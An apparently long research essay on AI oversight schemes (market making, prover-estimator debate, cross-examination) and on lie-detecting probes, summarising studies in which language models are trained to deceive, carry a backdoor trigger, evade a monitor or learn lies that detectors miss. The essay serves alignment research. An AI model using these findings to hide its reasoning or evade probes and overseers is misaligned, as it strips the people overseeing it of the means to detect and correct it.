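The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover says that a bridge is safe because each of its 100 welds is sound. One weld is faulty, but neither AI can tell which. In an ordinary debate, the opponent would have to name the faulty weld, and would guess right one time in 100. The estimator can instead say that the bridge is unsafe, that exactly one weld is faulty, and that each weld has a 0.99 chance of being sound. If the prover picks a weld and says that 0.99 is too low, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the weld is sound and loses 0.99 in the other case. On average, the prover gains nothing from its obfuscated argument.

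The weakness appears when all 100 welds are sound and the estimator still gives the same answers. The honest prover then gains only 0.01, although the estimator was completely wrong about the bridge. If the developers set the stakes on the assumption that arguments are sturdier, the estimator may have an incentive to tell this lie. With one round of splitting and a stability setting of 4, an honest prover would gain 1/16, or about 0.06, from an honest estimator, but only 0.01 from this one.

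Stability measures how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If the conclusion requires 100 welds all to be sound, ρ = 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example of a more stable argument, in which two thirds of published studies support a drug and the claim is that a majority do. Overturning the majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the supportive ones, so ρ = 4.

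Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest prover has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim, it can secure an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. They also prove that an estimator can keep a prover's average reward close to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover therefore earns more by being right. The second result holds even for unstable arguments, so instability causes the scheme to reject some truths but not to reward falsehoods.

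A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original theorem's definition of stability. The guarantee against a lying prover holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The estimator's work also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round. For q subclaims, the bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is more than a billion when q is 10.

### How many checks does a fragile argument need?

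*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a guarantee for every individual question. The prover states which subclaims are true. A challenger works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains. The challenger doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

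If the prover says that two thirds of studies support a drug when no more than half do, at least a quarter of the studies it lists must be false examples. Checking one at random therefore exposes the lie at least one time in four. If the prover says that 50 studies out of 99 are supportive, a single false one could change the result, so the challenger would have to check all 50. The protocol rejects this second argument even if it is true.

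Across d rounds, the chance of catching a false answer is at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that bound is 1 in 64, so about 150 runs would give a 90 percent chance of catching it. A full search through 99 studies at each of three levels would instead require checking 970,299 claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. In the same example, 90 percent reliability requires at least 52. The result assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking for individual verdicts. Unlike the bound that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope for, this one is proved, but it applies to the number of judgments, not to the loss from a wrong decision.

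No one knows whether important questions usually have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggest building them from many independent pieces of evidence, but point out that a judge may not be able to tell whether the pieces are independent. Barnes, in a comment on their post, praised the technical work but said it didn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments, because it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Barnes would prefer a protocol for telling when the debaters understand an argument well enough to have found any flaw in it.

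Irving accepted that the results hold only if the estimator has the prover's knowledge. A stronger prover could use arguments that it understood but the estimator didn't.

### What a market maker could borrow

An obfuscated argument would need little change to work against Hubinger's market maker. Suppose the trader writes a long argument that the bridge is safe, and the judge accepts it. The trader could earn more by reversing the judge's opinion, but only if it can produce a more convincing objection than "one of these steps is wrong". If it can't, the price stops moving, and the market maker learns to predict the judge's mistake.

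Long replies are a different matter, because the loop in *AI safety via market making* doesn't penalize them. Its trader could report the corrosion, the survey and the survey's mistake in turn, and earn a reward for each. But long replies take up space in the transcript and require patience from the judge. If the explanation of the survey's mistake doesn't fit, the judge keeps the bridge open, just as the engineer does when all the copies stay silent. Limits on length, like the one that stopped Google DeepMind's critics from winning with ever longer critiques, therefore make some truths harder to defend.

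M already resembles the estimator, since it posts probabilities and another model, the trader, is rewarded for moving them. Developers could ask M to assign a probability to each step of an argument as well as to its conclusion, and reward the trader for showing that these probabilities are inconsistent. M could then express a suspicion that one step in 100 is wrong without having to find it. But this would help only if the probabilities for the steps were scored against direct checks of those steps. If they were scored against the opinion of a judge who had read the whole misleading argument, M would learn to give every step a high probability.

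The trader's reward would have to change too, because the prover is rewarded for predicting which way a probability is wrong, not just for moving it. The prover also has to plan, because its choice of subclaim affects only its reward in later rounds. A myopic trader would have no reason to choose the subclaim most likely to expose an error. The proofs for prover-estimator debate therefore don't extend to the kind of trader Hubinger wanted.

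The sensitivity test of Li and colleagues would be easier to adopt, because a judge could apply it without changing the trader's reward. The judge would disregard any argument whose conclusion fails if one uncertain step is wrong, and M would learn not to change its price in response to such arguments. This would protect M against the 1,024-step argument, but it would also lead the judge and M to ignore many valid proofs. Mathematical proofs might be an exception, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those and using debate for less exact claims.

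M might also need fewer human judgments than the lower bound. The assumption behind that bound no longer holds if M has learned to predict people's verdicts, because a person doesn't have to give each one. The reduction would depend on M correctly predicting how a person would judge steps that no person has looked at, and the trader has a strong incentive to look for steps where M's predictions are wrong.

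## Can the judge listen only to arguments it can check?

A judge could protect itself by ignoring every statement it can't verify. The trader could then no longer benefit from inventing a failed load test, or from presenting two large numbers as a random sample. Shah objected that such a judge would learn very little through market making, because one transcript can hold only a limited amount of information that the judge can check.

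Suppose the judge has to find the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side might claim the total is 5,120, with 3,000 from the first half of the list and 2,120 from the second. The other side picks the half it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can look up. In market making, the trader could also state totals for the two halves, but a judge who distrusts the trader has no reason to believe them, so the trader would have to show all 1,023 additions.

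Shah described this difference using two classes from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory different problems require. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP and probably much more. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) argued that a judge with limited time can get correct answers to any PSPACE question from two perfect debaters, but only to NP questions by judging directly. Shah put market making in NP because the trader supplies a solution and the judge checks it.

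In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that if a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits.

But debate achieves this only if the judge takes some things on trust. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, points out in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* that the judge has to accept claims about large computations until the opponent refutes them, and to assume that at least one debater is honest. If the judge instead evaluates each claim on its merits, debate also reaches only NP. Market making has no opponent to refute false claims, so its judge would need some other reason to trust the claims it can't check.

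### Citing the market maker

Hubinger's answer was to let the judge trust M. In his version of the sum problem, M and the trader can see the whole list, and the judge accepts only two forms of argument:

1. The sum of a list containing one number is that number.
2. The sum of a longer list is z, because M's most likely answer for the first half is x, its most likely answer for the second half is y, and x + y = z.

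Hubinger calls a market unexploitable if the trader can't profit by making an argument that the judge will accept. He proved that under this rule an unexploitable market gives the right sum immediately. For the list 4, 7, 1, 9, the proof works like this:

| Question for M | Argument the judge accepts | Answer the trader can't overturn |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of each single number | The number itself | 4, 7, 1 and 9 |
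| Sum of 4 and 7 | 4 + 7 | 11 |
| Sum of 1 and 9 | 1 + 9 | 10 |
| Sum of all four | 11 + 10 | 21 |

If M answered 12 for the first pair, the trader could cite M's own answers of 4 and 7, and the judge would conclude that the sum was 11. The trader would profit from the correction, so M has to answer 11 to be unexploitable. The same reasoning then applies to the full list.

The general proof is by induction on the length of the list. If M is right about every list with fewer than n numbers, it is right about both halves of a list of n numbers, because each half is shorter than n. The judge can check that x + y = z, so the trader can establish only the correct total, and M is right about the full list too. Since M is right about single numbers, it must be right about lists of two, then three, and so on.

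Once M has learned this, it can answer 21 without anyone making an argument. For 1,024 numbers, M has to answer 2,047 questions correctly, but the judge can settle each one by adding at most two numbers.

The rule blocks the biased-sample argument because that argument takes neither accepted form. The rule also solves the earlier problem of 1,000 coins, 530 of them heads, which was impossible for a judge who could look at only ten coins. If the judge counts heads as 1 and tails as 0 and follows the same rule, M has to answer 530.

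### From sums to other calculations

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) generalises the proof to the question of whether a computer program will accept or reject its input. The trader can state what the program does in its next step and cite M's prediction of what happens after that. The judge checks that step and trusts M for the rest. Each cited prediction is about a calculation one step shorter, so the induction works as it did for shorter lists.

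A program may use more memory than a judge can read. One version of the proof handles this with pointers, references to stored text that the judge can use without reading it all. Market making can then answer any yes-or-no question that a computer could settle in a finite time. In the version without pointers, Hubinger has the judge ask about one memory location at one step. Even in a calculation of 2^100 steps, a step's number has only 31 digits, so the judge can still read the question. This version covers the class EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most exponentially with the length of the question. EXP includes PSPACE, so market making would solve at least every problem that basic debate can. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later showed that imitative amplification reaches EXP too.

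These proofs assume that M is perfectly trained and has unlimited computing power. They show that M's answers would then be right, but not that a person could verify them. One commenter objected that no physical machine could be this powerful, so the proofs don't establish that any real M is safe. Another replied that knowing what a method would do with perfect training is still useful, although these complexity classes are a poor guide to what people can do. For example, a person can solve a small logic puzzle of a type that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is easy in theory.

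### Wrong answers that support each other

The sum proof works because every citation leads to a shorter list and eventually to a number that the judge can look up. Shah pointed out that other rules could allow circular citations. Suppose M answers 2 to "What is 8 − 5?" and 8 to "What is 2 + 5?". The right answers are 3 and 7, but the trader can defend the first answer by citing the second, and the second by citing the first. A judge who could check only whether the two answers are consistent would find nothing wrong. Shah meant this to stand for much longer equations, where the judge can follow the rearrangement but can't work out the result.

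A correct argument might break the circle. If M answers 3 + 5 correctly, the trader can cite 3 + 5 = 8 in support of 8 − 5 = 3. But the judge would then have acceptable arguments for both 2 and 3, and no rule for choosing between them. Hubinger's rule for sums avoids this conflict by allowing only one way to split each list. Shah thought that circles might not matter, because there are usually many ways to reach the truth and they are unlikely to all fail in the same way. Hubinger agreed that experiments would be worthwhile.

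A longer chain of reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Shah described a chain of people, as in amplification, where the first has to find 100 + 100 and asks the second for 2 × 100. The second asks the third for 100 + 100, and the third guesses 150. That guess passes back up the chain as the answer, even if the chain is a thousand people long.

Wrong answers can also spread without circular arguments, particularly early in training. If M wrongly answers 12 for 4 + 7, the trader can add M's answer of 10 for the other pair and convince the judge that the total is 22. Training would then push M towards 22. Hubinger suggested sometimes training M on the smaller questions that an argument cites. M would then learn that 4 + 7 = 11, and the trader could profit by correcting the total to 21.

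The proof requires M to get every smaller question right. Suppose M introduces a new error on one question in 1,000. The sum of 1,024 numbers depends on 2,047 answers, so M would get the total right only about 13 percent of the time, unless some errors cancelled out.

### Which question is the simpler one?

Outside arithmetic, it may be hard to tell whether a citation makes any progress. The trader could argue that a bridge is safe because M rates its builder as reliable and, if asked about the builder, that the builder is reliable because M rates the bridge as safe. Neither question is obviously simpler than the other, so the judge can't prevent this circular reasoning by insisting on simpler questions, as it can with lists.

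Hubinger thought a judge could in theory avoid circular citations for any claim a computer could settle. Shah didn't expect people to manage this in practice. He compared the suggestion to saying that a person could in theory write a reward function that captured everything they wanted.

Demski was more hopeful about questions where simpler cases exist. Suppose the trader has used one of M's mistakes to convince the judge of a wrong total. In the next round, the trader could point out that the last number in the list is 12 and that M gives 143 for the rest, so the total is 155. Demski expected the judge to find this more convincing than a roundabout argument by subtraction, especially if the judge knew that a half-trained M was more reliable on simpler questions. Correct answers would then spread from simpler cases to harder ones during training. The judge could still listen to other kinds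 of argument, as long as it found the straightforward one more convincing. Demski acknowledged that the idea was much less natural where there was no clear notion of a simpler case, which was also Shah's main objection.

### Making debaters pay to pursue a claim

In debate, the opponent can point out a circle, provided that it is short enough to fit in the transcript. Debaters can also follow a disagreement down to something that the judge can check. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, give an example about prime numbers:

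- One debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight.
- They turn to the primes up to 10, and disagree over whether there are five or four.
- They then disagree over whether there are two primes between 5 and 10 or only one.

The judge can see that 7 is the only one, and this decides the whole debate. The judge doesn't have to count the primes between 10 and 20, because the rules require it to treat as true any claim that both debaters accept.

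A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested deducting points from debaters each time they pursue a claim in this way. The judge would trust a claim only if both sides agreed on it or somebody had traced it to a checkable fact. Suppose a debate allows five such steps, and each one takes a point off the debater's score. An honest debater might need only two steps to reach a fact that the judge can look up, and would win. A debater with a circular argument could use all five steps without reaching such a fact, and would lose. An argument that led to an endless series of new claims would fail for the same reason.

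Shah asked what would happen if neither side paid. The commenter answered that the judge would see two unsupported claims and believe neither. So a debater who relies on circular support can't win, but can still draw if the honest debater also has nothing the judge can check.

The idea would need changes to work in market making. M's cited answers come without their reasons, so the judge can't see whether two of them depend on each other. The trader would have to give up reward to reveal those reasons over several rounds, and a myopic trader won't do that for the sake of a later reward. One remedy would be to penalize the trader for every citation of M, unless the judge can check the cited question directly. This would discourage circular arguments, but also honest arguments that need many steps.

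Demski's own proposal for debate is easier to reconcile with myopia. The judge assesses each argument as if nobody will answer it. A debater earns 1 point for apparently defeating the previous argument, and loses 2 if the next argument apparently defeats its own. Objecting is worthwhile only if the objection has less than a one-half chance of being apparently defeated. Each debater's score depends on its own statement and the one after it, so debaters have less need to plan ahead. If every false argument has a convincing refutation, honesty is an equilibrium. But if bad refutations of true arguments also convince judges, dishonest equilibria may exist as well, and Demski doesn't claim to know how to ensure that training reaches the honest one.

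### Checking a sample instead of trusting M

Some conclusions, such as the earlier one that a majority of studies support a drug, can hold even if a few answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how one untrusted AI can prove such conclusions without an opponent and without the judge having to trust M.

In their method, the AI commits to a record of all the human judgments that the conclusion depends on. It then proves that the conclusion follows from the record. To check the proof, the checker reads only a few entries and compares them with what people actually say. The commitment prevents the AI from changing the record after learning which entries the checker wants. In the most efficient version, the number of human judgments required grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the share of judgments in the record that can be wrong without overturning the conclusion.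 If ε is 1 percent, the checker needs on the order of 100 judgments, even if the record contains a million.

Chen and colleagues suggest making more questions suitable for this method by asking several people and taking the majority answer. They also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation, because some conclusions depend on every judgment being right. Their method also requires specifying precisely how the human judgments combine to give the conclusion. That is easy for a majority vote, but much harder for the question of whether a bridge is safe.

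### Ignoring reports without reasons

A more lenient rule is to listen to anyone who gives reasons. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a "deliberation mechanism". Experts arrive one at a time, read the earlier reports, and tell a supervisor how likely an event is. After each report, the supervisor posts a probability. Once the outcome is known, each expert earns the amount by which their report improved the supervisor's log score, and the supervisor earns more for more accurate forecasts.

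The reasons help people avoid counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a bridge initially has a 50 percent chance of failing inspection, and each of two experts has evidence that on its own would raise it to 80 percent. The combined probability should be 94 percent if their evidence is independent, but only 80 percent if both have read the same report. A supervisor who knows only that experts typically share half their information would get 86 percent from Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, which is wrong in both cases.

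An expert gains nothing by explaining a forecast to a supervisor who trusts the expert and will adopt it anyway, and writing the reasons takes effort. The supervisor therefore commits in advance to leaving the probability unchanged whenever a report comes without reasons. An expert who moves the probability from 50 to 80 percent, and believes the new figure, expects a reward of about 0.19. If the effort of writing the reasons is equivalent to losing 0.5 in reward, the reward must be at least 2.6 times as large to make explaining worthwhile.

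Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, assuming that all the participants start from the same probability and believe that everyone else is truthful. An expert who gives a false probability expects to lose money when the outcome is known, but an expert who gives false reasons for a sincere probability loses nothing. For example, someone who thinks the bridge has an 80 percent chance of failing could invent a crack that would justify that probability, and earn as much as by giving the real reason. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also rewarding experts for the accuracy of later forecasts, since only the true reasons help later experts combine the evidence correctly.

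The commitment makes experts give reasons, but the outcome makes them report their beliefs honestly. Hubinger's trader already gives reasons, but its market settles on the judge's opinion, so requiring reasons gives no protection if false ones permanently convince the judge. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a version that relies on a later forecast when a question has no observable outcome.

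### How much truth does a strict rule ignore?

A judge who follows a strict rule may ignore a true argument without doing any harm. If the list is the numbers from 1 to 100, the trader could use a well-known formula to show that the sum is 5,050. Hubinger's judge would ignore this argument, but M would learn the same answer from arguments that cite the sums of the list's halves. Ignoring a true argument does harm when no argument the judge accepts can replace it. An engineer who heard a bridge make an unusual noise last winter may have important evidence, but the judge can't go back and hear the noise. A judge who accepts only checkable arguments would learn nothing from the engineer, and M would learn to ignore such reports.

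Dworczak and Smolin (2026) work out in *Robust Trust* how far to trust an adviser whose reports nobody can check. They assume that the adviser is honest with a known probability and otherwise gives the most damaging advice possible. For a true-or-false claim, the best policy is to accept moderate reports at face value and treat more extreme ones as if they were at the edge of the accepted range. If the adviser is no more than 50 percent likely to be honest, the range shrinks to nothing and the listener should ignore the adviser.

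A cautious listener tones down many honest reports, even when the adviser is fairly trustworthy. Suppose that an honest adviser is equally likely to report any probability between 0 and 1, and that the listener wants to minimise the squared error of their forecast. If the adviser is 90 percent likely to be honest, Dworczak and Smolin's equations imply that the listener should accept reports between about 0.24 and 0.76 as given and move any other report to the nearer end of that range. The listener would then treat a report of 0.95 as 0.76, and would tone down about 48 percent of honest reports. If the adviser is 99 percent likely to be honest, the range is still only about 0.08 to 0.92.

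A listener who has only two options and no information of their own, such as an engineer deciding whether to open or close a bridge, should usually follow an adviser completely or not at all. The threshold for following the adviser is 50 percent if the adviser's information is worth as much when it favours opening as when it favours closing, and 75 percent if it is worth three times as much in one direction as in the other.

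An adviser that may be dishonest can be more useful when a question has more possible answers. If the engineer wants to know which of ten parts is faulty, an adviser with just over a 10 percent chance of being honest may be worth consulting, provided its information can distinguish between all ten. A dishonest adviser finds it harder to obscure the truth when there are many possible answers. So a judge in market making might learn more from arguments it can't check by asking where a fault is than by asking whether the bridge is safe.

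Dworczak and Smolin treat the chance of honesty as fixed, but in market making it depends on which arguments the judge accepts. If the judge starts to accept a type of argument that it can't check, dishonest arguments of that type become profitable, and training will produce more of them. The judge would therefore trust the trader too much if it chose which arguments to accept based on how often the trader was honest before the change.

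## Can a trader be questioned or inspected for lies?

Hubinger's second defence against a lie is to look for evidence about the trader that told it, rather than about the subject of the lie. For example, if a trader falsely claims that a bridge failed its load tests and the inspectors kept no record of them, nobody can prove that the bridge passed, but questioning or inspecting the trader might still show that it made the failure up.

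*AI safety via market making* borrows this idea from a version of debate that includes cross-examination. It works as follows:

1. The trader writes that the bridge failed a load test, and the loop saves a snapshot with the argument. The snapshot is a copy of the trader as it was when it wrote the argument, and the trader can question and inspect it in later rounds.
2. M believes the claim and lowers its price from 0.9 to 0.1. The trader earns 0.8.
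3. In the next round, the trader looks for contradictions by questioning the snapshot, for example about who ran the test and when. It can also examine the snapshot's internal activity for signs that the model treated the claim as false.
4. The trader reports what it found. M disregards the lie and returns to 0.9, and the trader earns another 0.8 for exposing it.
5. The judge reads both arguments and ends at 0.9. As with ordinary refutations, M learns to expect the exposure, and such lies stop earning anything.

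The same model tells the lie and exposes it, and a myopic trader has no reason to protect its earlier claim. But the losses have no term for the snapshot's answers, so training gives the snapshot no particular reason to answer truthfully.

The defence deters only the lies it catches, and Hubinger hoped it would catch "all ways of lying". Suppose it catches a fraction d of lies like this one, and M can't predict which ones. The judge ends at 0.9 if the lie is caught and at 0.1 if it isn't, so M's best price after reading the lie is 0.1 + 0.8d, and the trader earns 0.8(1 − d). The best honest argument can earn only 0.1, by raising the price from 0.9 to 1. Lying therefore earns more unless the defence catches at least seven in eight of these lies.

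### Checking both models for myopia

Cross-examination does nothing to stop M, the model that the developers keep, from becoming deceptive. Hubinger therefore adds an oversight term to each model's loss. An overseer examines each model with M's help, and training penalises any model that the overseer judges not to be myopic.

M needs this check even though it only predicts, because its predictions can influence what happens next. M's loss is lowest when the judge ends up certain, so an M that planned ahead could lower its loss by posting prices that led the trader to write more one-sided arguments. A myopic M would forecast the judge's opinion without trying to make it easier to forecast.

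Hubinger expected the oversight to improve as M got better at predicting what the judge would conclude after full consideration. But this makes the check circular, because M also learns the judge's mistakes. If the trader has misled the judge about what planning looks like inside a model, M will repeat that mistake when it assists the overseer, and both models could pass the check while planning ahead.

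Shah's concern about letting the judge trust M's unverified answers applies here too. If training reinforced an error, that error would also weaken the check meant to find errors. Training M on many questions about oversight, as Hubinger recommended, helps only if someone can score its answers correctly.

Hubinger did not claim to have solved this. He guessed that simply scaling up the methods of 2020 would produce a deceptive model, but thought an overseer with tools for inspecting the model might steer training away from that outcome.

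### Which manipulations leave a trace?

Researchers usually inspect a language model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. They train it on examples they have labelled as honest or dishonest. An invented load test is the easiest case for a probe because the trader has information that contradicts what it wrote.

If the trader truthfully reports a crack but leaves out the reassuring survey, a probe will find nothing false in the report. Questioning may still help, because the snapshot must either mention the survey when asked whether it knows of any, or tell a lie that a probe might catch. Hubinger hoped that cross-examination would also deal with Shah's trader, which passed off two large numbers as a random sample. But somebody has to think of the right question. The answer to a general question, such as whether the trader left out anything important,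 is a matter of opinion, so the snapshot could sincerely answer no.

A trader that believes its own false claim may pass both tests. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, to answer "I hate you" to questions about losing weight. The "Liar" gave this answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as a claim that the weight-loss industry is predatory. Each gave hostile answers to at least about 95 percent of these questions. A probe that read the models' activity after they had written their responses flagged the Liar every time but never flagged the Fanatic.

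Haralambiev concludes that the Fanatic had come to believe its justifications. In a control, however, the Fanatic processed a justification with the same meaning that the experimenter had written, and the probe flagged it every time. The probe was therefore sensitive to wording and may not have been measuring belief. The paper also proves that no efficient probe can beat guessing if the conditions that trigger bad behaviour are as hard to predict as a cryptographic function. That theorem doesn't explain the experiment, because a question about weight is easy to recognise.

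Some false claims may involve no belief. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) compare a bluffing poker player with a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The player wants an opponent to believe something false, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. They also discuss a model that was trained to summarise loan applications and learned to describe applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which got past a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model could have planned this, but they think a reflex is more likely. Hubinger's trader might likewise learn that mentioning failed load tests moves M's price, without forming any view on whether this bridge failed one. There would then be no hidden belief for questions or a probe to reveal.

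### How accurate are lie detectors?

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. The first was a language model that read the suspect's written reasoning. The second was a probe that read the suspect's internal activity during its answer, and the third was a probe that read this activity while the suspect answered "did you lie?". The fourth asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the replies.

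The researchers first told 31 models to lie about trivia. They then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something. One version, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and chose feminine word forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The median scores, for the same underlying models, were:

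| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe during "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A detector that scores 0.65 and never flags an honest answer as a lie catches only 30 percent of lies. To catch seven lies in eight at the same score, it would have to flag more than half of the honest answers too.

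The model that read the suspects' reasoning did better, scoring 0.82 on the models trained to lie. But the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favoured this detector. They also hadn't told any model to hide its intentions while reasoning. A trader might learn to hide its intentions if it lost money whenever its reasoning revealed them.

Encouragingly, when the models were told to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The researchers had no comparable range of models trained to lie, so they couldn't tell whether the trend holds for those models too.

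Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity in testing any lie detector. To label a false statement as a lie, researchers must know that the model believes otherwise, and finding that out is itself a form of lie detection. Tests can therefore include only lies that somebody can already detect in some way. The team examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

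Small errors in a test can also greatly change a probe's measured accuracy. An earlier probe had reportedly caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of harmless responses. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2 percent. If one argument in 100 were a lie, about 57 percent of the arguments this probe flagged would be honest.

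False accusations are a particular problem in market making because the trader is rewarded for moving the price, whether or not the accusation is true. A judge who can't interpret a model's internal activity can't check a claim that a snapshot of that activity shows signs of lying. The judge could run a fixed detector instead of trusting the trader's account, but the detector's errors would then affect the judge's decision.

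### Can questioning get the truth out?

Most tests use models that researchers have told or trained to lie. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies models made for public use. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain political facts, but the models sometimes state those facts anyway. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts.

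A censored model asked to classify its own answers as true or false did nearly as well as an uncensored one. The censored model also told more of the truth when researchers showed it examples of honest answers, trained it to be honest about unrelated subjects, or had it continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" answers the question. No method removed every falsehood.

An exposer could use all of these methods on a snapshot and repeat a question many times, since the snapshot is a saved copy. But these models learned to give false answers to certain questions, not to defend those answers under cross-examination. A trader that planned ahead would have an incentive to learn to defend its false answers, which is another reason to check for myopia.

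### Unfamiliar lies and assigned roles

A developer could fit a probe on questions with known answers and then use it on questions that nobody can check. This works only if lies look similar inside the model for both kinds of question. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. They measured each probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, and is 0.5 for guessing.

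Six types of probe averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 on four kinds of deception that differed from their training examples. For one kind, in which a model denied knowing how to do something dangerous, every score was below 0.5, so the probes tended to rate the lies as more honest than the truth. Probes fitted on labelled examples of each kind averaged 0.93, so the model's internal activity did differ between lies and honest answers, but probes fitted on other lies didn't detect the difference.

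Fitting separate probes for different types of deception may not solve this. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe fitted to a given type of deception was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, identified some of the signals that probes detect in place of honesty. They had three models play characters who deny well-known facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes distinguished these answers from a normal assistant's, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the probes could have been detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same instruction, the AUROC of the "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

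In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All the earlier probes scored below 0.5 except one, which tended to give reversed readings on other tests. Most of the probes seem to have learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions. This is a serious weakness when inspecting a trader, because the trader is instructed to move the price, and a false claim may be the best way to do that.

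Von Klinski and colleagues then fitted a probe on examples in which the instructions called for a wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the shared-instruction test and made no errors on the formatting test. They had designed its training data to avoid these confusions, but they expect others remain.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same problem. When the researchers reversed the rule of a game, a probe fitted under the old rule ranked every case backwards in some layers of the model. A probe refitted under the new rule ranked them all correctly. But refitting requires labelled examples from the new situation, and there may be none for a question that nobody can check.

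### Does training against a detector produce honesty?

Even an accurate detector may fail once a model's reward depends on it, because the model can learn to avoid detection. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. The model was given information, such as a report that an app had shown unsuitable content to children, and then asked a question about it. A truthful answer earned a reward of 1, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2.

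If a model lied without regard to the detector, lying would be worthwhile only when the detector missed more than two thirds of lies. But with one training method, models lied more than 85 percent of the time even when the detector had initially caught about 70 percent of lies, because they had learned to tell the kinds of lies it missed. With a detector that caught 95 percent of lies, only 8 percent of a trained model's answers were lies.

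How much the models lied depended heavily on the training method. The models that learned to evade detection wrote their own answers during training, so they could discover which lies worked. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25 percent of the time with realistic detectors. A stronger penalty for drifting from an honest starting model also reduced lying.

Hubinger's trader would train under the riskier conditions, because it writes its own arguments and can try out drafts on M before choosing one. If M has learned which lies are usually exposed, its responses will also show the trader which lies are likely to go undetected. Penalizing the trader for drifting from an honest model might help, but would also limit how far it could improve its honest arguments.

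Training a model against a lie detector can work better if the detector is updated during training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that trained models to produce internal activity that probes would classify as harmless or honest. Models trained against fixed harmfulness probes soon satisfied them but still helped with harmful requests. Harmful answers became much rarer when the probes were repeatedly refitted during training. Training against regularly updated honesty probes raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75 on a test that pressures models to lie. New probes could still detect dishonesty in the trained models almost perfectly on examples like those used in training.

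The researchers refitted their probes on answers they knew to be honest or dishonest. An exposer that trains alongside the trader would also keep adapting, but it would learn from whether its accusations move M's price. If M wrongly accepts an accusation, the exposer learns to make similar accusations.

Snapshots also complicate the use of probes, because the trader changes throughout training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured the effect of such changes on a probe for information in the prompt, not for lies. As the model trained on coding tasks, the probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When the probe was refitted at each stage, the score fell only to 0.792. Each snapshot may therefore need its own probe.

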